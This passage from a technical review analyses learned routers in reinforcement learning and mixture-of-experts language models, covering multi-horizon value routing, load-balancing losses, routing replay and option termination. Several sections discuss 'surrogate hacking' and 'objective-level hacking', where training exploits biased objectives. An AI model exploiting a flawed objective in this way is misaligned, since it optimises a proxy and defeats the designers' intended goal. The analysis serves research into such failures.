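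With all ratios at 1, moving the router in this direction raises the average raw mixture, but the next normalisation subtracts the increase. So the gradient keeps pushing the router towards heads with higher raw values, even though this never increases the surrogate.

If the program differentiates through $m$ and $\sigma$, the gradient is instead

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_t \big(u_t - \bar{u} - L\,\tilde{A}_t\big)\frac{\partial \bar{A}_t}{\partial \phi},$$

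where $\bar{u}$ is the average ratio. While every ratio is 1, both $u_t - \bar{u}$ and $L$ are zero, and the router gets no gradient at all.

Suppose that in a batch of four samples the long head's advantages are −6, −2, +2 and +6, and the short head's are all zero. With equal weights, the mixtures are −3, −1, +1 and +3, which normalise to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

In the first case, the gradients for the long head's logit on the four samples are −0.17, −0.06, +0.06 and +0.17. A flexible router that follows these gradients until it converges will use the short head for the two bad actions and the long head for the two good ones. The mixtures are then 0, 0, +2 and +6, and their average has risen from 0 to 2. Normalising them gives −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. The surrogate is still zero at ratio 1, but the policy now has a worse learning signal, which discourages the disastrous action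 only as much as the slightly bad one and doesn't encourage the slightly good one.

In the second case, the router doesn't change until the policy does. Suppose the policy's first update changes the four ratios to 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1. The gradients for the long head's logit are then +0.0017, −0.0017, −0.0017 and +0.0017, about a hundredth of the largest gradients in the first case. On the disastrous action, the gradient now favours the long head, the reverse of its direction in Sun's derivation. The router then reinforces changes the policy has already made, which is useful if they were good but entrenches them if they came from a misleading head.

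The ratios soon move away from 1 as PPO reuses the batch, so the router gets some training even in the second case. The small size of the gradient offers little protection, because PPO programs usually train with Adam. This optimiser scales each parameter's steps by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a parameter can move quickly even if its gradients are always small. Either version of the program could therefore end in collapse, but the causes would differ, and only the first case matches Sun's account.

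Sun addresses part of this objection by pointing out that the program normalises only after mixing, so the router still works with raw numbers on unequal scales. That is correct and explains why the first case is harmful, but it does not supply a gradient in the second case when the ratios are 1. The paper does not specify which case applies. The second is more likely if the program follows ordinary practice, because the usual line of PyTorch code for normalising differentiates through the mean and standard deviation unless the programmer detaches them. The public training code could show which case applies, but the released model files cannot, because they contain only the policy networks.

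### A router that gets no gradient

An obvious fix is to stop the policy's loss from training the router. Sun's second experiment replaced the learned router with a formula,

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-|\delta_i|/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-|\delta_j|/\tau}},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the one-step error of head $i$ and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights react. For example, with $\tau = 0.5$, errors of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 give weights of 0.56, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.02. The idea is to trust the heads that are predicting well.

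Over five seeds, the 0.5 head took a large share of the weight and the return again stayed poor. The model from this experiment wanders aimlessly, according to the notes Sun released with it. Sun calls this failure the "Paradox of Temporal Uncertainty". The 0.5 head only has to predict the next few rewards, which are mostly small and regular, while the 0.999 head has to predict whether the craft will land hundreds of steps later. Predicting the next few rewards is much easier, so the formula gives more weight to the 0.5 head, although that head carries almost no information about landing. The difference in scale adds to the bias, because a head with values in the hundreds will normally have larger absolute errors than a head with values near 1, even if their relative accuracy is the same.

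The one-step error is also a questionable measure of unreliability. If a head's values were exactly right and the craft responded predictably to its engines, $\delta$ would equal the advantage of the action, so a large $\delta$ would mean that the action mattered. For example, an engine burst might turn an expected crash into an expected landing 100 steps later, a difference of 200 points at the end. The value would change by about 181 points in the 0.999 head and by practically nothing in the 0.5 head. The formula would then give almost all the weight to the 0.5 head, just when the policy could have learned something important about landing.

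So removing the gradient eliminates one way the router can fail, but the router still needs a criterion related to the external objective. A different criterion can work. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) also mixes value heads by a fixed formula, but it uses Q-learning, in which the agent learns $Q(s,a)$ and mostly takes the action with the highest value. The formula shifts weight to the longer horizons when the heads' combined values clearly favour one action, and to the shorter ones when the actions' values are similar. The agent uses the mixture only to choose actions, and each head keeps learning from its own errors.

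Albelaihi and Altahhan tested this on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Over all of training, their agent averaged 203.6 steps per attempt, compared with 216.5 when the same five heads had equal weights. The best method with a single discount factor did about as well as equal weighting. On LunarLander their formula did not help, averaging −122.6 points compared with −116.1 for Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Both scores are far below 200 because these agents used a simpler kind of value estimate and trained for only 200 episodes. The formula was also sensitive to the size of the rewards, since it compares values on a fixed scale.

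### Target Decoupling

Sun's remedy, called Target Decoupling, removes the router from the policy's training. The value network keeps all four heads and learns to predict at every horizon. The policy learns only from the 0.999 advantage. The value loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathcal{L}_{0.999} + c\,(\mathcal{L}_{0.5} + \mathcal{L}_{0.9} + \mathcal{L}_{0.99}),$$

where $c$ sets the importance of the three shorter heads. These heads are now auxiliary tasks. They may help the shared layers of the value network to learn useful features, but their advantages never reach the policy. There are no weights left for the surrogate to exploit.

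Sun compared Target Decoupling with an agent that had only the long-horizon head, running five seeds of each and comparing returns over the last tenth of training. Target Decoupling's worst seed had a higher return than the other agent's worst seed, and its five results were closer together. A Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming that they have the same spread, gave $p = 0.316$. If the two methods were equally good on average, a difference at least this large would appear in about a third of such experiments.

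This is very weak evidence of an improvement, although five seeds per method could easily miss a real one. The true difference would have to be about two standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The better worst seed is little evidence by itself, because if the two methods were identical, Target Decoupling would still have the better worst seed half the time.

Sun suggests that the worst seed did better because the router was removed, but the comparison cannot show this because neither agent had a router. The two agents differ only in the auxiliary heads. The case for removing the router depends on the contrast with the failed routing experiments, where it is again unclear whether the router's training or the shorter horizons caused the failure.

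Sun also hypothesised that the auxiliary heads might help by reducing the variance of the long-horizon advantage within a batch. A reader asked for a test of how the auxiliary losses affect variance, and the revised paper reports the result. After early training, the variance curves with and without auxiliary heads were indistinguishable, so the data did not support the hypothesis.

The paper's claims changed a lot in spring 2026. In the abstract of the first posting, dated 10 April, Sun claimed that the method "achieves optimal sample efficiency and asymptotic performance" and completely eliminates the policy collapse caused by routing. Another early abstract added that the improvements were statistically significant and that the agent consistently passed the threshold for solving the task. The late May version drops these claims, gives the $p$-value of 0.316 and says that Target Decoupling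 is not meant as a general performance booster. The subtitle also changed, from "Overcoming Surrogate Hacking" to "Diagnosing Temporal Routing Pathologies".

The revised paper is more credible, and Sun deserves credit for reporting the negative results. But anyone who cites the April abstract as evidence of a significant gain is citing a result Sun has since withdrawn.

### Horizon selectors in other agents

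No independent group appears to have repeated Sun's experiment. The closest parallel, *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), mainly uses a different algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored past experience. Instead of weighting several heads, *AdaGamma* trains a small network to set the discount factor in each state, between 0.9 and 0.999.

They first trained this network to reduce the squared one-step error, $(r + \gamma(s)V(s') - V(s))^2$. Because $\gamma(s)$ is part of the target, lowering it makes the target depend less on the uncertain later estimate $V(s')$. This can reduce the error without teaching the network which states need a long horizon. In a robot navigation task, the network produced an average discount factor of 0.911, with a standard deviation of only 0.0014 across 2,048 test states, even though the loss included penalties for approaching the limits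 of the range. Without those penalties, the discount factor went to 0.9 everywhere. A version that evaluated the discount factor on separate data also ended at 0.9 in all three tasks for which Wang and colleagues report it.

The remedy was to compare the one-step estimate with a five-step return, using a separate reference discount factor and a stop-gradient on this target. Lowering $\gamma(s)$ no longer reduces the loss automatically, because the estimate still has to match the longer return. With this loss, $\gamma(s)$ averaged 0.971 with a standard deviation of 0.022, about fifteen times as large as before. Removing the extra penalties made hardly any difference, so the new target prevented the collapse.

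Wang and colleagues' results support Sun's second failure better than the first. In both, the criterion is small prediction error, the shortest horizon is selected, and the policy's surrogate plays no part. The results also show that a collapsed selector doesn't always ruin the agent. In the navigation task, the collapsed network scored only slightly lower, at 26.4 compared with 27.2. On Humanoid, a simulated human body control task, the version that used separate data scored 616, while SAC with a fixed discount factor of 0.99 scored 5,371. Another baseline in the same study adjusted the discount factor by a rule based on uncertainty and scored 6,606, so uncertainty is not always a bad guide to the horizon.

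There is also a learned softmax gate over horizons that mostly works. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent ten sets of action values with different discount factors and trained a gate to mix them. The gate's loss is the squared one-step error of the mixture at a discount factor of 1. The resulting update for logit $j$ is proportional to

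$$\delta\, w_j\,(Q_j - Q_{\text{mix}}).$$

This is the softmax gradient that Sun derives, multiplied by $\delta$. Since $\delta$ is positive when the mixture was too low and negative when it was too high, the gate shifts towards the heads whose values would correct the error. A head therefore doesn't gain weight simply by having a high value. The discount factor in the target is also fixed, so the gate cannot reduce its error by shortening the target's horizon.

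Samiei and colleagues' agent faced three grid-world tasks in a row, each worth at most 40 points, and scored between 36 and 40 in every run. The gate did not reliably find the best horizon. In the third task, it settled in four seeds on a discount factor that works well alone, but in five others it gave more weight to poorer ones. In every seed, the agent still learned to reach that task's main reward, worth 36 points, before it disappeared. The worlds were small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state and action, so the results are weak evidence about neural networks trained with PPO. But they show that a softmax over horizons need not fail when its loss measures something other than the size of the advantages.

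### The missing controls

Sun lists calibrated heads, stop-gradient routers and other environments as future work. Calibration would mean dividing each head's advantages by their own standard deviation before the router mixes them. If the router still collapsed, the difference in scale could not be the main cause of the collapse. If it stopped collapsing and the agent learned to land, Sun's explanation would have much stronger support.

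A stop-gradient router would keep the same architecture but block the gradient from the policy's loss. The simplest version would leave the weights at their random starting values, and an agent with equal weights would serve nearly the same purpose. Albelaihi and Altahhan describe a precedent for fixed mixing in PPO, a 2024 method by Nafi and colleagues that combines advantages at several discount factors with the same weights in every state. If Sun's agent also failed with fixed weights, the shorter horizons would be the cause. Running the learned router with and without the batch statistics detached would test the gradient argument directly and require changing only a line or two of code.

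Experiments in other environments would test the remedy as well as the failure. LunarLander rewards a very long horizon, so using the 0.999 head for the policy is a natural choice there. Sun suggests that in tasks with more randomness, the 0.999 advantage may be too noisy, and 0.95 or 0.99 might work better. Target Decoupling still requires the designer to pick the policy's discount factor by hand, which is the problem a router over horizons was supposed to solve.

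## Choosing among expert networks

The router in Sun's agent weights the learning signal and is not used after training, whereas the routers inside large language models choose which parts of the network compute the output. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses on each token. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the active share at typically less than 10%.

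### Scores, selection and gradients

Let $h$ be the vector that represents a token when it reaches the layer. The router multiplies $h$ by a matrix of learned numbers, which gives a score $z_i$ for each of the $N$ experts, and softmax turns the scores into weights $w_i$. The layer keeps only the $k$ experts with the highest weights. If $I$ is this set and $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

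$$y = \sum_{i \in I} w_i\, E_i(h).$$

With four experts and scores of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the weights are 0.51, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.07. If $k = 2$, the first two experts run and the output is $0.51\,E_1(h) + 0.31\,E_2(h)$. Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1.

The loss sends a gradient to the chosen experts only, in proportion to their weights, and to the router through those weights. As before, let $b_j$ be the rate at which extra weight on expert $j$ raises the loss. For a chosen expert, the gradient on its score is $w_j(b_j - \bar b)$, where $\bar b$ is now the sum of $w_i b_i$ over the chosen experts only. For an unchosen expert, it is $-w_j \bar b$, or zero if the model rescales the weights. Neither of these last two values depends on what the unchosen expert would have produced. The selection itself has no gradient, because a small change in the scores either leaves the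 set the same or abruptly swaps one expert for another.

### Module collapse

An expert that the router never chooses cannot improve, and the router gets no evidence of whether it would have been useful. Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional regression problem. The data follow two straight lines with some noise, and a router sends each point to one of three linear modules. Two of the modules start with such large errors that the router picks the third for nearly every point, and the other two are trained only when the router explores. The third module ends up as a compromise that fits neither line well.

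For example, suppose half the data have input 1 and target 1, the other half have input 2 and target −2, and each module multiplies its input by one learned slope. A slope of 1 fits the first half perfectly and a slope of −1 fits the second. The three modules start with slopes of 0, 5 and −6. Their squared errors are 1, 16 and 49 on the first half and 4, 144 and 100 on the second, so the router sends everything to the first module. The best slope that module can learn for all the data is −0.6, which gives an average squared error of 1.6, although two modules could have brought the error to zero.

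At that point, the squared error on the first half of the data is 2.56 for the first module and still 16 for the second. The second module would become the better choice there once its slope fell below 2.6, but the router would first have to send it data for several updates while it was clearly worse. Rosenbaum and colleagues note that the router correctly identifies the best module at that moment.

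Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) report in *Modular Networks* that a trained model whose modules have collapsed has a lower log-likelihood than one whose modules have not. Log-likelihood measures how much probability the model gives to the correct outputs, and training tries to raise it. A collapsed model is therefore worse by its own training objective, just as an error of 1.6 is worse than zero in the example. So this kind of collapse is a failure to optimise the loss. If the router were exploiting the loss, the loss would improve while the external objective suffered.

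The two problems need different remedies. More exploration or a better training schedule can fix a failure to optimise, but would probably make an exploit worse.

Overfitting is closer to an exploit, because the training loss falls with no gain on new data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Kirsch and colleagues found that modules raised training accuracy but not test accuracy. Their router had overfitted to specific features, and a more constrained router reduced the problem considerably. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe the same danger in regression, where a router that can send every point along its own path ends up fitting the noise.

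Kirsch and colleagues also measure collapse, using two entropies: one of the router's weights on each input, and one of the weights averaged over a batch. In a healthy router the first is low and the second is high, because the router makes a definite choice for each input and different choices for different inputs. In a collapsed router both are low. In their two-module test problem, the first entropy fell to zero while the second settled near $\log 2$, its maximum. Sun could have used these two measures to tell a router stuck on one horizon from one that made sharp choices depending on the state.

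### Training the choice and the experts in turns

Kirsch and colleagues avoid collapse by alternating between two steps, a version of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. The program stores a choice of modules for every training example, at first a random one. In the first step it takes a batch of examples, draws a few alternative choices for each from the router, and compares them with the stored choice. It keeps the one with the highest value of

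$$p(y \mid x, a)\; p(a \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct output and $a$ the choice of modules. The first factor measures how well those modules predict the output, and the second is the probability that the router gives to that choice. In the second step the program holds the stored choices fixed and takes many gradient steps. The modules learn to predict the outputs of the examples assigned to them, and the router learns to predict the assignments. Kirsch and colleagues found that taking enough gradient steps between reassignments was critical, presumably because the modules need time to become good at their share before the next comparison.

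The router is trained directly to match the stored choices. This proxy stays close to the task because the logarithm of the product above is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The bound leaves out the contribution of every other choice, and the product's second factor gives some advantage to whatever the router already favours.

One test used the Penn Treebank, a collection of 0.9 million words, where a network had to predict the next word. Perplexity, the usual score, is lower when the model gives the correct words more probability. With one module chosen out of 15, the alternating method reached 229.7. Training the router with a simple policy gradient gave 240.8, and noisy top-k gating, which adds random noise to the scores before the selection, gave 422.6. A network that used the same module for every word scored 247.4, so a badly trained selector can do worse than a fixed module. The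 alternating method also did worse than fixed modules when it chose three out of 15, scoring 246.5 against 241.3.

Storing a choice for every example makes sense when the program passes over a small dataset many times. It is much less practical for a large language model, which processes most of its training text only once or a few times.

### Load-balancing losses

Large models usually rely on an extra term in the loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form,

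$$L_{\text{aux}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that the router sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average weight it gave that expert. The designer multiplies this term by a strength $\lambda$ and adds it to the loss for the task. If each token goes to one expert and all experts get equal use, the term is 1. If one of four experts takes every token with an average weight of 0.97, the term is 3.88.

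The fractions $f_i$ come from counting, so they have no useful gradient, and training acts on the average weights $P_i$ instead. For a single token, the softmax formula gives a gradient proportional to

$$w_j\,(f_j - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_i w_i f_i,$$

on the score of expert $j$. Minimising the term therefore lowers the score of any expert that is busier than average and raises the scores of the others. Whether an expert is any good at handling the token does not enter into it.

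*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons why designers want experts to be used evenly. The first is to prevent collapse. The second is to keep the hardware efficient, because experts often sit on different chips and the whole system waits for the busiest one. Preventing collapse only requires that every useful expert gets enough training, which may be possible even with quite uneven use. But the hardware runs best when all experts are used equally, whatever the text is about.

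The balancing loss is not even an exact measure of balance. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes that balanced routing does not minimise it. Suppose there are two experts, and the first receives two thirds of the tokens, each with a weight of 0.51, while the second receives the remaining third, each with a weight of 0.99. The first expert's average weight across all tokens is only about 0.34, and the loss comes to about 0.90, lower than the 1 that perfect balance would give. A router could in principle lower the loss in this way without balancing anything. This is a closer parallel to Sun's mechanism than collapse is, though a small one.

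### DeepSeek's bias adjustment

The Chinese company DeepSeek developed a rule that balances the experts without an auxiliary loss. The layer adds a separate bias to each expert's score when it selects the top $k$. After each batch, the program lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of the others by a small step. In DeepSeek's version, the bias affects only the selection, and the weights in the sum still come from the original scores. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) says that DeepSeek used the rule to train its V3 and V4 models.

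Suppose an overloaded expert has a score of 0.60 for some token and an idle one has 0.55. With steps of 0.001, the gap closes by 0.002 after each batch, and after 26 batches the token goes to the idle expert. The router's original scores have not changed, so the first expert's is still higher.

This keeps the balancing rule out of the gradient. The task loss trains the router's scores and token counts set the biases, so neither can directly distort the other. But the rule still aims for equal counts, so it can send a token to the second-best expert, just as an auxiliary loss can. Training then improves that expert on such tokens, so the diversion also affects what the experts learn.

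### What balancing costs

Without balancing, the gate comes to use some experts far more than others. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) tracked how far the load of the busiest expert exceeded the average in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. This measure settled at 6.14 without the auxiliary loss and 2.48 with it.

Balancing the load between experts clearly helps only when the task needs more than one expert's capacity. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) tested two small experts on handwritten digits and added an increasing skew towards one of them. Accuracy fell as the load became more uneven, and a balancing penalty prevented the drop. When the experts were wide enough for one to solve the task alone, collapse onto one expert hardly affected accuracy.

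The clearest evidence of a drawback comes from artificial data, where the right answer is known. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* generated data from a fixed number of linear rules, fitted a model with more experts than rules, and penalised uneven use of the experts.

In this 2026 paper, strong penalties cut the share of runs that found the rules to between 0.25 and 0.45. Success could fall even when the data used all the rules equally often, so the penalty interfered with training even when its target was correct. When the least-used experts were then removed without retraining, models with free weights needed only about as many experts as there were rules, while strongly balanced models needed nearly all of theirs.

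In language models, how much balancing harms performance depends on how many tokens the program balances over. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that balancing within each micro-batch, the small group of texts that one device processes at a time, gave worse performance and less specialised experts than balancing over the whole batch. In a model with 43 billion parameters, whole-batch balancing made each training step 5.8% slower. Adding a very weak micro-batch term reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, with a minimal drop in performance. DeepSeek's bias rule produced more specialisation than micro-batch balancing but less than the whole-batch loss.

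This is probably because a micro-batch may contain only a few documents. If they are all code, balancing the load within the micro-batch spreads the code over every expert, so none can specialise in it. Balancing over a large, varied batch lets one expert take the code and another the poetry while keeping their total loads even.

This also qualifies an argument in *LoRA-Mixer* (2025), which proves that a common quadratic balancing loss is lowest only when all experts are used equally on average, and concludes that such losses hinder specialisation. Experts can be used equally on average and still specialise perfectly if the different kinds of input are equally common. Balancing conflicts with specialisation when some kinds are more common than others, or when the batch is too small to represent them.

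*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) combines the two aims. One term in its loss rewards a sharp choice of module for each image, and the other rewards even use of the modules across the batch. On 100 classes of photographs, accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as chance would predict.

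The bias rule has worked less consistently. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* found that with tuned settings the load evened out quickly and stayed even. But in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a step size of 0.001 led to far more uneven loads as the number of experts grew.

### Different experts in sampling and in training

The router's choices can cause a second problem in reinforcement learning. Training a language model this way usually involves two programs, one that generates responses quickly and one that computes the gradients. Both use the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently. These differences change the output only slightly in most networks, but in an expert layer they can send a token through a different expert when the scores for the last available slot are nearly equal, such as 1.0003 and 1.0001.

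Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routers chose different experts in the training and inference programs. About 10% of the routers did so, and 94% of tokens were sent to different experts in at least one layer. Even repeated passes under identical conditions could give different choices.

These differences distort the probability ratio on which PPO depends. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the ratio into two factors,

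$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)},$$

where $\mu$ is a token's probability in the generating program and $\pi$ its probability in the training program. The first factor is the disagreement between the programs, and the second is the change in the policy since it generated the response. A change of experts can affect either one. If a token has a probability of 0.30 with one set of experts and 0.20 with another, a switch between them changes the ratio by a third even if the parameters are the same.

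### Replaying the recorded routes

Routing replay removes this source of disagreement. The program that generates a response records which experts each layer chose for each token, and the training program then uses the same experts. It still computes their weights with the current router, so the loss can change how much each recorded expert counts, but not which experts are used for that batch. DeepSeek calls this Keep Routing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes it as crucial for stable training and says DeepSeek has used it since V3-0324, but gives no figure for its effect.

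Ma and colleagues report that replay roughly halved the KL divergence between the two programs, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. They then trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems for up to 180 steps. The model has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The basic algorithm was GRPO, a variant of PPO that calculates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

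The table gives the best average score on four mathematics tests. GSPO is a variant that uses one probability ratio for the whole response. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) corrects each token's contribution for the disagreement between the programs, up to a cap.

| Starting model | Updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO with replay | Alternative without replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 48.8 (crashed at step 120) | 68.1 | GSPO: 66.8 |
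| Fine-tuned | 1 | 62.2 (crashed at step 60) | 71.8 | TIS: 66.2 (crashed at step 105) |
| Base | 1 | 61.7 (crashed at step 105) | 70.7 | TIS: 69.2 |

No run with replay crashed. Replay's largest gains were over runs that crashed, and it was ahead by only 1.3 to 1.5 points when the alternative did not crash. In the run that crashed at step 60, more than 10% of tokens eventually had probabilities that differed between the programs by over a factor of two, compared with fewer than 0.01% in the runs with replay.

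In contrast, Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, found that with one update per batch, replay reduced the disagreement but did not raise scores, and the simplest algorithm with an importance-sampling correction did best. They suggest that the results differ because Ma and colleagues' runs were too short and used more precise arithmetic for generation. When Zheng and colleagues made two, four or eight updates per batch, leaving out either replay or clipping made training collapse early.

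The paper's explanation is that replay biases training, because it trains the model as if it would use the recorded experts, although the current router might choose others. This bias matters less when the policy changes a lot between batches, because replay then prevents larger errors. With two updates per batch, replaying routes recomputed by the training program worked better than replaying the routes from generation, since it leaves the first update unbiased. With four or eight updates, replaying the routes from generation worked better.

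*Relax* (2026) reports that replay cut the disagreement by about 38% on two training systems, but the reward curve was the same with and without it. Reducing the disagreement apparently helps mainly when training would otherwise break down.

Frozen routes also bring back the problem of untrained experts. If an update makes the router favour a new expert, replay keeps that expert out of the calculation, so it gets no gradient. *PR²* therefore adds a small predictor that estimates which experts the router will favour after the next few updates, and records those instead. The predictor learns to match the current router, and a stop-gradient prevents its loss from changing the router. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the method scored 40.3%, against 28.0% for ordinary replay and 30.9% for GSPO.

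### Objective-level hacking

None of these results establishes that training exploits the disagreement. Dong, Fu and colleagues argue that it does, in the same work as the token-weight experiments described earlier. They use the term "objective-level hacking" for training that follows a distortion in the objective even though the reward itself is sound.

Let $X_t$ be a token's contribution to the intended objective, and let $\rho_t$ be its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program. Since the generating program supplies the data, the objective that training actually improves differs from the intended one by approximately

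$$\Delta J \approx \sum_t \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(X_t,\; \frac{1}{\rho_t}\right),$$

which is the covariance identity from before with $1/\rho_t$ as the weight. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the training program gives it 0.01, the token turns up twice as often as it should and counts double. The objective is too high if such tokens tend to make positive contributions.

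The formula shows that the updates are biased. The ratio $\rho_t$ depends on the old parameters, so it stays constant during an update, and the policy can only shift probability towards tokens that are weighted too heavily. The formula doesn't show that this eventually widens the gap between the programs; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

Dong, Fu and colleagues ran these experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each step used 128 mathematics problems, 16 responses to each problem and four updates. They measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of $\rho_t$ over all tokens. In the first experiment they added truncated importance sampling, which multiplies the doubled token's contribution by 0.5 and so cancels the bias. This correction does nothing directly to make the programs agree, but the mismatch grew much more slowly, though it still grew, and validation scores improved. This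 is good evidence that the biased objective contributes to the growth.

The second experiment compared upper clipping margins of 0.2, 0.24 and 0.28, with the lower margin fixed at 0.2. Tighter clipping made the mismatch grow faster, although clipping affected only 0.15% to 0.24% of tokens at the start. Clipping removes some tokens from the update, so it too acts as a weight that depends on the token. GSPO clipped about 15% of responses at first without the same growth, so the amount of clipping can't be the whole explanation. These results are consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that training needs clipping, because every run in this comparison used it.

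The third experiment started from GSPO and used token weights of 1.2, 2 and 3, which brought the growth back. The independent random weights had a standard deviation of 0.2, as large as the smallest deliberate change, so it is informative that they did not cause growth.

The process can reinforce itself. The two programs differ most on improbable tokens, so a larger mismatch distorts the weights further. Once training had begun to fail, returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent the collapse.

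According to this explanation, the policy exploits the token weights. The router is part of the policy and learns from the same biased objective, but none of the experiments isolates its contribution. The evidence that the router plays a special role is a comparison with a dense model, which has no separate experts. Over the same training steps, the mismatch rose by 88% in the expert model (from 0.0142 to 0.0266) and by 2% in the dense model (from 0.01059 to 0.01081). Dong, Fu and colleagues conjecture that the faster growth "may stem from expert activation inconsistency". But the dense model also had 7 billion parameters instead of 30 billion and trained on different problems.

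Ma and colleagues' results make the conjecture more plausible. The mismatch grew in their runs without replay and stayed small in those with it, which suggests that differences in routing account for much of the growth. But it does not follow that the router learned to produce those differences because they improved the objective. A direct test would repeat the token-weight experiment with the routes replayed, and then with the router's parameters frozen. If the mismatch grew as fast with a frozen router, the router's training would not be driving it.

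## Choosing when a sub-policy should stop

Routers in language models choose experts separately for each token. In some agents, a selector instead gives one component control for many steps, so the agent must also learn when to end that control. Such a component is called an option, and it consists of a sub-policy, which picks the actions while the option runs, and a stopping rule, which gives the probability $\beta_o(s)$ that option $o$ ends when the agent reaches state $s$. When the option ends, a higher-level policy, called the policy over options, picks the next one. The full definition also includes the set of states where an option may start, but most learning methods let every option start in any state.

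For example, a robot crossing a building could have one option for leaving a room by the east door and another for leaving by the north door. A good stopping rule would end either option at the door, where the robot has a new decision to make.

### Training the stopping rule on the return

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes an agent that learns its sub-policies, their stopping rules and its policy over options together from the return. The designer specifies only the number of options.

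Let $Q(s,o)$ be the value of continuing with option $o$ from state $s$, and $V(s)$ the value of letting the policy over options choose again. An agent that arrives in $s$ while running $o$ can then expect a return of

$$U(s,o) = (1-\beta_o(s))\,Q(s,o) + \beta_o(s)\,V(s).$$

Raising $\beta_o(s)$ changes this at the rate $V(s) - Q(s,o)$, which is $-A(s,o)$ if $A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$ is the advantage of continuing. Bacon and colleagues prove that the gradient of the return $J$ for the stopping rule's parameters $\vartheta$ adds up these effects:

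$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s,o} \mu(s,o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s)}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s,o).$$

Here $\mu(s,o)$ is how often the agent arrives in $s$ while running $o$, with later arrivals discounted. Training makes an option more likely to stop where choosing again is worth more than continuing, and less likely where continuing is worth more.

This is the softmax gradient again, with two components, "continue" and "choose again". But if the policy over options always picks the option with the highest value, the comparison never favours "continue". $V(s)$ is then the largest of the values $Q(s,o)$, so $A(s,o)$ is never positive and training never lowers $\beta$.

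Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9.8 in some state. The gradient pushes the second towards stopping and leaves the first alone. But the values are noisy estimates, and if the first option's estimate later dips to 9.7, the gradient pushes it towards stopping too. It never pushes either option towards continuing. A little randomness in the policy over options barely helps. If the policy picks at random 10% of the time, $V$ is 9.99, so the better option's advantage is only $+0.01$, while the other's is $-0.19$. Over a long training run, options therefore tend to shrink to a single step.

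The shrinking of sub-policies differs from the failure that Sun describes because it doesn't have to reduce return. Bacon and colleagues point out that single actions are in theory enough to solve any such task. Shrinking removes the long-lasting behaviour that the designers hoped for but didn't include in the objective.

Their first demonstration used FourRooms, a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal, and the option-critic recovered faster than two agents without options. Its options were most likely to stop near the doorways, although the reward was not tied to doorways. In three of four Atari games, the option-critic with eight options beat DQN, a well-known earlier agent. For the Atari agents, they counteracted the shrinking by adding 0.01 to $A(s,o)$, which favours continuing with an option that is almost as good as the best.

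### A price on switching

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) treats this margin as a deliberation cost $\eta$, a penalty the agent receives each time an option ends. The gradient uses $A(s,o) + \eta$ in place of $A(s,o)$, so training favours continuing unless the current option is worse by more than $\eta$. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, the average penalty per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.9 reduces that penalty from $\eta$ to about $0.11\,\eta$.

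Without a price, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100% in their Atari agents. With one, options in the maze game Amidar lasted much longer and ended mostly at junctions. The scores, however, varied erratically with the price:

| Price $\eta$ | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| 0.010 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
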